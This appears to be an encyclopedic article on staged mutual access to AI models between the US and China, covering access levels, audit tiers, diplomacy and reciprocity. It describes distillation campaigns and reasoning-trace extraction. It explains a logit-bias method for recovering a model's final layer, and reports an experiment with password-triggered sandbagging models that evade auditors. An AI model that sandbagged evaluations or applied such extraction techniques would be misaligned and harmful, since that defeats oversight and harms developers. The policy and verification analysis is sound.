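# Graduated schedules for mutual access to AI models between rival states

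## What is a graduated schedule of mutual model access?

A graduated schedule of mutual model access is an agreement under which two rival states let each other examine their artificial intelligence models in stages. A model here means a large neural network like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each side first lets the other question a model from outside. Later stages give access to more of the model's inner workings, and each stage begins only if both sides kept to the terms of the previous one. The idea draws on arms control, where inspections let each hostile government check whether the other is keeping its promises, and on AI evaluation, where outside specialists test a model for dangerous abilities. As of December 2026, the main candidates are the United States and China.

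No government appears to have published a complete schedule. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, a smaller step than letting each other test them.

Any such arrangement has a host and a visiting evaluator. The host is the state, or the developer within it, whose model the other side examines. The visiting evaluator is the team that examines the model on behalf of the rival state. Under a mutual schedule, each state hosts the other's evaluators and sends its own abroad.

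### Why a state would want to look, and why its rival would hesitate

One reason to examine a rival's model is to find out what it can do. A government may fear that the model could find flaws in its power grid's software or help someone design a pathogen. According to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), worry about each other's models helped bring Washington and Beijing into talks.

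The other reason is to check a promise. Suppose both governments promise to test whether each new model could help make biological weapons, and to block that kind of help. A foreign tester who asks the public version a dangerous question and gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter caught the question. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a released product can hide how capable the underlying model is. An evaluator who can have the filter switched off can tell the two cases apart. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a state that limits its own AI while its rival does not may end up at a strategic disadvantage, so it may refuse any limit it cannot verify on the other side.

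States already study each other's models without asking. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes US officials weighing extra security reviews of Chinese models. It also describes a Chinese vulnerability database reporting what it called a backdoor in Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic. Such study is limited to what developers have already released. A schedule would add access to unreleased models and to the internals of closed models.

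The host worries first about theft. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that whoever steals a model can run it without its developer's protections, and that thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies. Even without stealing the model, a rival can imitate its abilities using only its answers. Testing can also expose weaknesses, since a tester who learns which phrasing gets past a safety filter can attack every product that uses the filter. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that the visitor has secrets to protect too. A good test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and a host that sees the test in advance can train its model to pass.

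Most of what researchers know about managing these risks comes from companies that invite outside evaluators to test their models. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by such evaluators unlikely, and think companies can reduce the danger through measures such as nondisclosure agreements and temporary accounts. That judgement applies poorly to rival states, because a commercial evaluator that leaks risks its reputation and a lawsuit, while a rival state's team may include people whose job is to collect secrets for their government. Harack makes a similar point about confidential computing, a technique that lets a machine process data without revealing it. It may be good enough for commercial models, but Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on current versions against a determined United States or China.

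### Terms for the parts of a model

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the full model elsewhere and ignore the developer's rules on its use.

Activations are the temporary numbers a model produces as it processes a particular input. They change with each input, while the weights stay the same. Gradients, which also appear in definitions of deep access, measure how much a result would shift if someone changed each weight slightly. A cook estimates something similar by adding a pinch of salt to find out how strongly it affects the soup.

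Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Logits are the raw scores that the model gives each possible next token before one is chosen. Someone who can see the logits learns how the model scored every possible token, including close alternatives that the text doesn't show.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's behaviour. It can teach a model new skills or undo the effects of earlier training. Evaluators use it to bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary questions do not reveal.

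Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. It takes many queries to the original model but no access to its weights.

### Depths of access

Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs without seeing its internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, treats it as the minimum access an auditor should have, because it yields evidence about the actual system. Because black-box tests don't rely on a model's internals, they also usually still work after the developer has rebuilt the model.

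Grey-box access goes beyond a model's outputs but is still partial. It may include logits, some activations or limited fine-tuning. White-box access is full access to the internals, including activations and gradients. It may or may not include possession of the weights, a difference that matters a great deal between rivals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls access "de facto white-box" when evaluators can indirectly run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its weights.

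Researchers define these levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count logits as grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues include them in the lowest of their four levels of company audit, alongside ordinary querying. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong, uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of an AI agent's actions, but not to the model's internals. Two governments could therefore agree to "grey-box access" and expect different things. A workable agreement would have to list the permitted operations: which scores the evaluator may read, how many fine-tuning runs the host will allow, and on what data.

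A graduated schedule would also have to cover information about the model and the time allowed, as well as depth of access. Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model from information about it, such as what went into the training data, and from the time allowed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Visitors may learn less from three days of deep access than from two months of shallow access.

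### A four-step sketch

In its simplest form, the schedule first permits queries, then adds access to logits, then fine-tuning, and finally internal access at a controlled site. Each step keeps the earlier permissions.

| Step | What the visiting evaluator may newly do | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Queries | Send inputs and read outputs | Everything behind the outputs |
| 2. Logits | Read the raw scores for possible next tokens | Activations, gradients, weights, and any change to the model |
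| 3. Fine-tuning | Have the host train a copy of the model on the evaluator's data, then query the result | Activations, gradients and weights |
| 4. Internal access at a controlled site | Study activations and gradients on secured machines | Possession of the weights |

Suppose the United States and China each name one model and open the first step for 20 working days. When the period ends, each government checks whether the other honoured the step by supplying the model it had named and keeping its visiting team within its permissions. Each also checks whether the other's model and access conditions were comparable to its own. If both are satisfied, each gives the other access to its model's logits. If one supplied an outdated model, the other can withhold its logits until it gets a comparable one, or it can order a rollback, which is a return to a shallower step or to no access.

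The order of the steps is debatable. Charnock and colleagues class both logits and fine-tuning as grey-box access, but the sketch separates them because fine-tuning lets the visitor change the model's behaviour as well as observe it. A government that fears losing safeguards more than exposing its engineering might prefer to let visitors inspect some activations under supervision before it allows fine-tuning.

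The obvious alternative to a graduated schedule is a single inspection agreement, which sets one permanent depth of access at the start. The START treaties on strategic nuclear weapons, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites as a model of intensive monitoring between states with little trust, defined the permitted inspections in advance. With a fixed depth, the two sides bargain once, inspectors learn one set of rules, and nobody has to argue every few months over whether to go further. But negotiators must choose the depth when they trust each other least. If they settle on queries, they may never learn about behaviour that only internal access would expose. If they insist on internal access, each government has to open its most valuable technology to a rival that has not yet kept any promises about it, so they will probably reach no agreement.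 A schedule postpones the hardest part of that choice, but it requires a new decision at every step, and any of those decisions can go wrong.

A schedule also differs from the levels of access that researchers have proposed for company audits. In a schedule, the depth of access depends on how the parties have behaved, while in the audit proposals it depends largely on how much is at risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update and white-box access for a model with a sharp jump in ability. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels, from a few weeks of testing to continuous verification that they call "treaty-grade". The two principles can conflict, because a model alarming enough to justify white-box scrutiny might appear in the first month, when the rivals can still only ask it questions.

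### Three questions for anyone drafting a schedule

Drafters have to decide how each side will check a step. The visiting evaluator needs evidence that the model it is testing is the one the host actually uses, and the host needs evidence that the visitor took nothing the terms didn't allow. Both should expect serious cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report written largely with the United States and China in mind, assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading verification. Shallow access gives little protection against that. At the lowest audit level in Brundage and colleagues' scheme, auditors take most of a company's statements at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment. The first step of a schedule therefore relies most on the host's word, when the rival has the least reason to believe it.

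Drafters must also settle what moves the schedule forward or back. The terms "honoured" and "matched" become unclear when the two countries' models differ in ability, because the same permission then exposes more on one side than on the other. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks as developers alter their systems, and a schedule that takes years to complete would outlast many generations of models. Drafters would need to specify whether a new model starts again at queries or keeps the depth of access its predecessor had reached. They would also need to specify who decides that a breach has occurred, and whether a dispute over something else, such as chip exports, can pause the schedule.

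The hardest problem is that good conduct at a small step may not predict good conduct at a large one. A government that hopes to steal weights at the fourth step has every reason to behave well at the first, where it cannot reach any weights. Good conduct at an early step is informative only to the extent that a state with bad intentions would have found it harder to behave well. Queries do offer one temptation, because a visiting evaluator can collect the answers and use them for distillation. A rival that passes up the chance gives up something of value, but the host learns from this only if it can tell that the rival did so.

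## Who has proposed staged access, and how much do rivals allow now?

Brundage and colleagues have published the closest thing to a schedule of staged access, which they wrote for private auditors of AI companies. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rank audits by how much confidence they can justify. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine access to a model with information about it. The AALs also cover the company as a whole and specify which kinds of cheating the auditors could catch.

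| Level | Access | Duration | Rough cost | What auditors can detect | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Queries to several versions of a model, its logits and written reasoning; a few company documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; any deliberate concealment |
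| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Grey-box access; samples of training records; staff interviews | Months at least | $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion among several parties; compromised monitoring systems or chips |
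| AAL-4, very high assurance | Weights, training data, tamper-evident records, short-notice site visits | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in established cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The figures are also for audits of companies. Two governments auditing each other would probably spend more, since they would need cleared staff and people to watch the visiting auditors.

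An AAL-1 audit resembles the first two steps of the four-step sketch combined. Auditors send queries, read logits and can switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. After three weeks of testing, they might report finding no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, though a more skilled tester might have found some.

At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests to check the reported results. They look for sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance during a test. They also compare statistical signatures of the model they examined and the model the company has deployed. A rival state would badly want that comparison, because it would suspect the host of supplying a substitute model. But auditors at this level still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

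AAL-3 drops most of that assumption. The auditors can look anywhere in the company for years and use records of computing power to search for undisclosed training runs. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high, and a rival government is such a party.

AAL-4 is designed to work even if the host is hostile. Several teams with no shared dependencies would inspect sites without warning, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Hardware attestation would supply cryptographic evidence of what the chips were running. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged this "treaty-grade" level not yet feasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best. They thought AAL-4 might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The audits that specialists can already perform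 therefore depend on the host's cooperation.

Brundage and colleagues mention the US-China case only in passing, as one purpose for which AAL-4 may eventually be necessary. Their requirement that auditors be independent third parties, free from commercial and political influence, would be hard to apply there because a visiting evaluator works for a competing government. The two states could hire a neutral team from a third country, but each would then have to open its models to people it did not control and its rival might recruit.

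### What specialists propose for Washington and Beijing

Most published advice on the US-China case recommends that officials discuss how to test AI while each country keeps testing its own models. It does not go as far as letting either country query the other's unreleased models.

In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies. The experts would compare testing protocols and methods of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They would begin with the risks of cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two countries might later agree on red lines or restrictions on releasing models, but only after gradual confidence-building had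 restored a minimum of trust.

That gradualism resembles a schedule, but MacCarthy and Schonander reject two things a schedule needs. They do not want either side to make concessions in return for action by the other, and they want to keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

MacCarthy and Schonander's main example is a 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They say neither leader's policy depended on the other's. The governments negotiated when and where to announce the policies, but each would have kept to its own anyway. This is a good argument for measures that a country wants for its own sake, such as better tests for dangerous abilities, but a much weaker one for model access. A host gains little from having a rival examine its model and takes on several risks, so its main reason to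 agree is that it gets to examine the rival's model in return.

Sheehan (2026), a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* argues that each country should reduce the dangers of its own models whatever the other does, while the two share warnings and some testing methods. Sheehan thinks a safety measure adopted as a half-hearted concession would not work, because the problem keeps changing and needs sustained effort. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that the approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

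Sheehan does not expect either government to take the other's word. If Chinese officials claim to be testing for a particular danger, their American counterparts can ask how, and the answers will often show whether anyone has thought seriously about it. Such a conversation gives some evidence of competence but almost none about a particular model, since officials who understand a test can still conceal a bad result.

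Sharing methods is also risky because, as Sheehan notes, working out how to test for a new ability can come close to working out how to build it. Sheehan suggests sharing a technique only when it adds far more to safety than to capability. In Sheehan's hypothetical example, a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

Singer, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, is more exact about what the two countries should share. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) proposes that they discuss how to organise red teams, but not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. Mutual testing would make the prompts hard to keep secret from the first step, because a visiting evaluator has to send them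 to the host's model. The host could record every one unless the two sides found a way to hide them.

Singer also thinks China has more to contribute now than in 2024, when the two governments last held formal AI talks. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the lab's results as similar to Anthropic's. If the two countries' tests already give similar results, their experts have a reasonable basis for agreeing on a common set.

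Several Chinese scholars want the same kind of exchange. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests subjects for the group, including evaluation methods, incident reporting and expectations for testing before release. Xiao would start smaller, with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Xiao also criticises Washington for seeking talks on shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda.

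Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai places more weight on reciprocity. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai supports a mutual exchange of evaluation and red-teaming methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone. A schedule would face this objection as soon as the parties had to choose the tests. If American specialists wrote the tests and set the pass marks, Beijing could regard even symmetrical access as an American inspection.

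Dong (2026), another Tsinghua scholar, goes furthest towards mutual examination. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* argues that rivals need not rebuild trust before they cooperate, and points out that Cold War arms control relied on seismic sensors, satellites and inspections. Dong wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, and systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography could let outsiders check some of these facts without seeing the weights. Dong admits that the arms control comparison has limits, because developers update models rapidly and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Dong calls for continuous, jointly designed verification but does not say which access should come first.

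Others want the talks to produce limits. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who hopes for safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants a less ambitious crisis mechanism, with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both goals too ambitious for the next phase.

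Supporters of binding limits need a schedule most, because a government that accepts a limit on its own AI will want proof that its rival has done the same. Two countries that only compare methods can manage without seeing each other's models. Yet McGuire also wants tighter export controls on technology for China and, like Sheehan and Singer, would keep those controls out of the safety talks. That removes the concession Beijing is most likely to want in return for accepting limits.

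### What the two governments have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Singer, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted an end to export controls. The governments held no further official talks on AI for two years.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. In late September, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said the two sides had held a first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The same consultations dealt with tariffs, which is a problem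 for anyone who wants safety kept apart from bargaining.

Days later, after a summit in Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November, while China's State Council called them an AI dialogue and set the exchange for November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general, so the American text does not limit the talks to future systems.

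The channel is meant to let either government warn the other quickly about a serious incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what a notification would contain. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that this was still unclear and that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel. Even a well-run channel would carry only what the sender chose to disclose. It could still help governments prepare for an access schedule, since those that test each other's models will need a quick way to report an accident or a suspected breach.

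Some of the details may have been on the agenda for the US-China talks in November. A person involved on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that the countries planned to take up specific issues next. The account's commentary on the November talks, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggests a shared scale for grading AI risks and rules on which incidents each side must report, how fast, and what should happen if it fails to. It also calls for wider international participation, but does not propose that either country test the other's models.

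Bessent came slightly closer to proposing staged access on 10 November, with his remarks about exchanging testing practices. The Straits Times noted that in September, when the leaders agreed on the alert system, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. As it stands, each government can affirm the understanding, like the nuclear statement of 2024, without showing the other anything.

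It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. Bessent's reported account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a session. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the session as planned for that month. The article proposes that the dialogue move on to what developers must do before they release a system. If the governments agreed on such duties, each would have something concrete to verify in the other country.

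A schedule lasting several years would have to survive many shifts between cooperation and restriction in the wider US-China relationship. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes warm exchanges between the leaders and plans for another meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on the Monday of the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue.

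### What each side can examine now

American companies and the US government have recently been closing the most capable models to Chinese institutions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their own systems. By July the programme had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

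The refusal makes sense from Anthropic's position because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and a think tank studying the risk would have needed much the same access as a group trying to exploit it. Dong argues instead that access to leading American models follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. Both readings fit the facts. A schedule might reduce the dispute by stating in advance who may test a model, on what terms and for what purpose, but Anthropic's concern about misuse would remain.

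The US government soon took over part of the company's decision about access. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the government sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable, but it still limited Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States.

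The order matters for the design of a schedule because it covered use of the models as well as possession of their weights. An American developer could be forbidden even to let a Chinese team send queries. Washington would have to authorise the visits, and could stop them at short notice. Triolo calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive" in the United States, so authorisation may be harder to obtain than the technology for supervising the visitors.

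China's position is different because its developers release so much. MacCarthy and Schonander describe Chinese models as almost all open source, which in practice means that outsiders can download the weights. They can then read activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model without asking its developer. American evaluators already have more access to those models than the final step of the sketch would grant, since the host keeps the weights in that step.

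This openness complicates reciprocity. If Beijing offered access to a model that was already public, Washington would gain little in exchange for access to a closed one. If Beijing offered an unreleased model, it could fairly say that it was giving more than the written terms suggested, because China had already opened so many others without asking for anything in return. The Chinese company Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 alarmed people in Silicon Valley, Xiao writes, by showing how close such models had come to the American frontier. It also intensified a debate in Washington over whether Chinese firms had distilled American models. Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards. Access by query would be the shallowest step of a schedule, but it is already a source of conflict between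 the two countries.

On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers.

On those terms, an American evaluator could send questions to a restricted model running in China, but a Chinese developer installing the same model on a machine in a third country would be subject to the controls. The exemption fits the first step of the sketch well. It does not clearly cover a visitor who studies activations at a secured site, because that person would be learning about the technology itself. The American order of June covered even ordinary use. Two governments with such different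 rules might both agree to "queries" and then find that only one of them could begin without a special licence.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Two competing American companies have come closer to mutual testing than the two governments. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published their findings in parallel that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

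The terms resembled the first step of a graduated schedule. Both companies tested models from outside, and those models were already public. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards on its models, which it did not do for ordinary customers.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests in simulated settings, but that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a developer's rules when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini in some tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70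 per cent of the questions, which avoided many false answers but made the models less useful.

The results give modest support for letting outsiders query a model. Competitors can find real weaknesses in each other's models, and a company will sometimes publish a comparison that favours its rival. But neither company was looking for a secret weapons programme or a hidden model, and both operated under American law. Each could also check much of what it received against the product on sale, which visitors from a rival state could not do with an unreleased model.

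That same summer, in early August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude through its programming interface, which outside software uses to send requests to the model. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and called the decision disappointing. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

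Separating the two uses let safety testing continue through a commercial dispute. Rival states could write a similar separation into a schedule, but it would be hard to apply. *Wired* reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools that compared its coding and writing with those of OpenAI's own models and checked its answers to dangerous prompts. The host sees the same question about computer code whether it is meant for a safety test, a commercial comparison or the training of a competing model.

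## What does each step reveal, and what does it cost the host?

OpenAI and Anthropic quarrelled over ordinary queries, which a schedule would normally allow first. Whether queries should come first depends on how much of value the host gives up, which is separate from how much of the model a visiting evaluator can see.

Charnock and colleagues group the permissions evaluators could be given into three access levels. Access Level 1 (AL1) lets evaluators query the model, including a version with its safeguards removed, and read its written reasoning. AL2 adds log-probabilities, which are closely related to logits, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. AL3 adds activations, gradients and control over what the fine-tuning optimises.

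Rivals would probably want smaller steps than these. A host might allow queries to its public product long before it switched off any safeguards, and it might treat a remote connection to the model's internals differently from a supervised visit. Dividing the levels this way gives six steps.

### Queries to the public product

If a visitor gets dangerous help from the public product, other users could get it too, but a failed attempt shows very little. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) points out that such tests set only a lower limit on a model's worst behaviour, because nobody can try every input. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

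A host can lose from granting even the access it already sells. The best-documented losses in the US-China case have come through ordinary queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

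The number of exchanges then grew. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It also reported new campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February.

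The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the same complaint that month in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They named six companies and judged that the Chinese government probably knew. In *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, Ruberry (2026) reported that OpenAI had separately accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says the whole industry uses distillation to make smaller models. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself, but objects to the false accounts, the scale and the lack of permission. Its evidence includes internet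 addresses, payment methods and request records that outsiders cannot easily check, and it has a commercial interest in the dispute. The counts also measure how much material the labs collected, and show little about how far it improved their models.

A schedule would not have caused any of these campaigns, and refusing to adopt one would not stop them. But a host that opens an official channel for queries must assume that the visitor's government could pass the answers to its own developers.

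### Queries without safeguards, with the reasoning visible

At this step the host switches off its filters and may supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse. The host also shows the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. A visitor can then tell whether the model was refusing or lacked the knowledge, and may also catch a model that works out the right answer but gives a wrong one.

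None of this is reliable against a host that sets out to deceive. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested that situation with five versions of an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. One team trained two of them to hide their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three hid nothing, but the team could give them odd habits to make them look suspicious. A second team then had 160 person-hours to find the two that were hiding their ability, and could question all five and take some measurements of their activations.

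The second team judged one of the five models correctly, missing one cheating model and accusing all three honest ones. The cheating models that imitated a weaker model's answers were the hardest to spot. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't help, because the first team had trained the behaviour in directly and the models didn't need to plan it in words. The experiment cannot give a general detection rate, because it tested so few models with a single investigating team. Still, a dishonest government could prepare a model in much the same way.

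The host's losses rise sharply at this step, because it shows the visitor its model's reasoning, which developers work hard to hide and distillers want most. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's system added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. Another lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes academic experiments on the same weakness, which cost about $30,000. The providers have since blocked the methods used in those experiments.

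Limiting the subjects of the questions would only partly protect the host. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either. The distilled model also lacks the original's safeguards.

The model's answers can also do harm directly. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Visitors who ask a model like Claude Mythos to find flaws in widely used software will also learn any it finds. The two sides could reduce that danger by testing the model only on software written for the test.

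### Log-probabilities and logits

A model turns its logits into probabilities before it picks a token. If zᵢ is the logit for token i, the log-probability of that token is

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The last term is the same for every token, so the log-probabilities show the differences between logits but not their absolute size.

Log-probabilities let an evaluator measure rare answers more precisely. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only read text needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator with log-probabilities for the tokens in that answer can add them up to get its probability from one pass through the model. This works only for wording the evaluator has written in advance, and a slightly different dangerous answer needs its own calculation.

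Log-probabilities may also show that a host has changed the model partway through a visit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that most modifications affect all of a model's weights, so even the scores for a single token can shift noticeably. But a host can also train the model to produce misleading scores. In the sandbagging experiment, Taylor and colleagues found that copying a weaker model's whole probability distribution helped the sandbagging models escape detection.

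The classic evidence on what the host may lose comes from Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Their attack relied on the shape of a model's last layer. That layer takes a list of h internal numbers, g(p), which the model has computed from the prompt p, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W to get one logit for each token:

z = W · g(p)

Every list of logits lies in a space of h dimensions, where h is the model's width. The width is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. An attacker collects the logits for many random prompts and counts how many of the lists are independent of one another, a count that stops rising at h. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model used as a check, it stopped almost exactly at the true width of 2,048. A standard matrix calculation on the same data then recovers W, apart from an unknown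 h × h transformation.

No commercial service offered complete logits. Some did return the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and also let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more likely. By adding a large bias B to token i, the researchers pushed it into the visible five beside a reference token R. The logarithm of the probabilities then gave them the difference they needed:

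zᵢ − zᵣ = log pᵢ − log pᵣ − B

Repeating this for the whole vocabulary produced the full list. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed the results. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost about $2,000 for the first version and $8,000 for the second, but did not do so.

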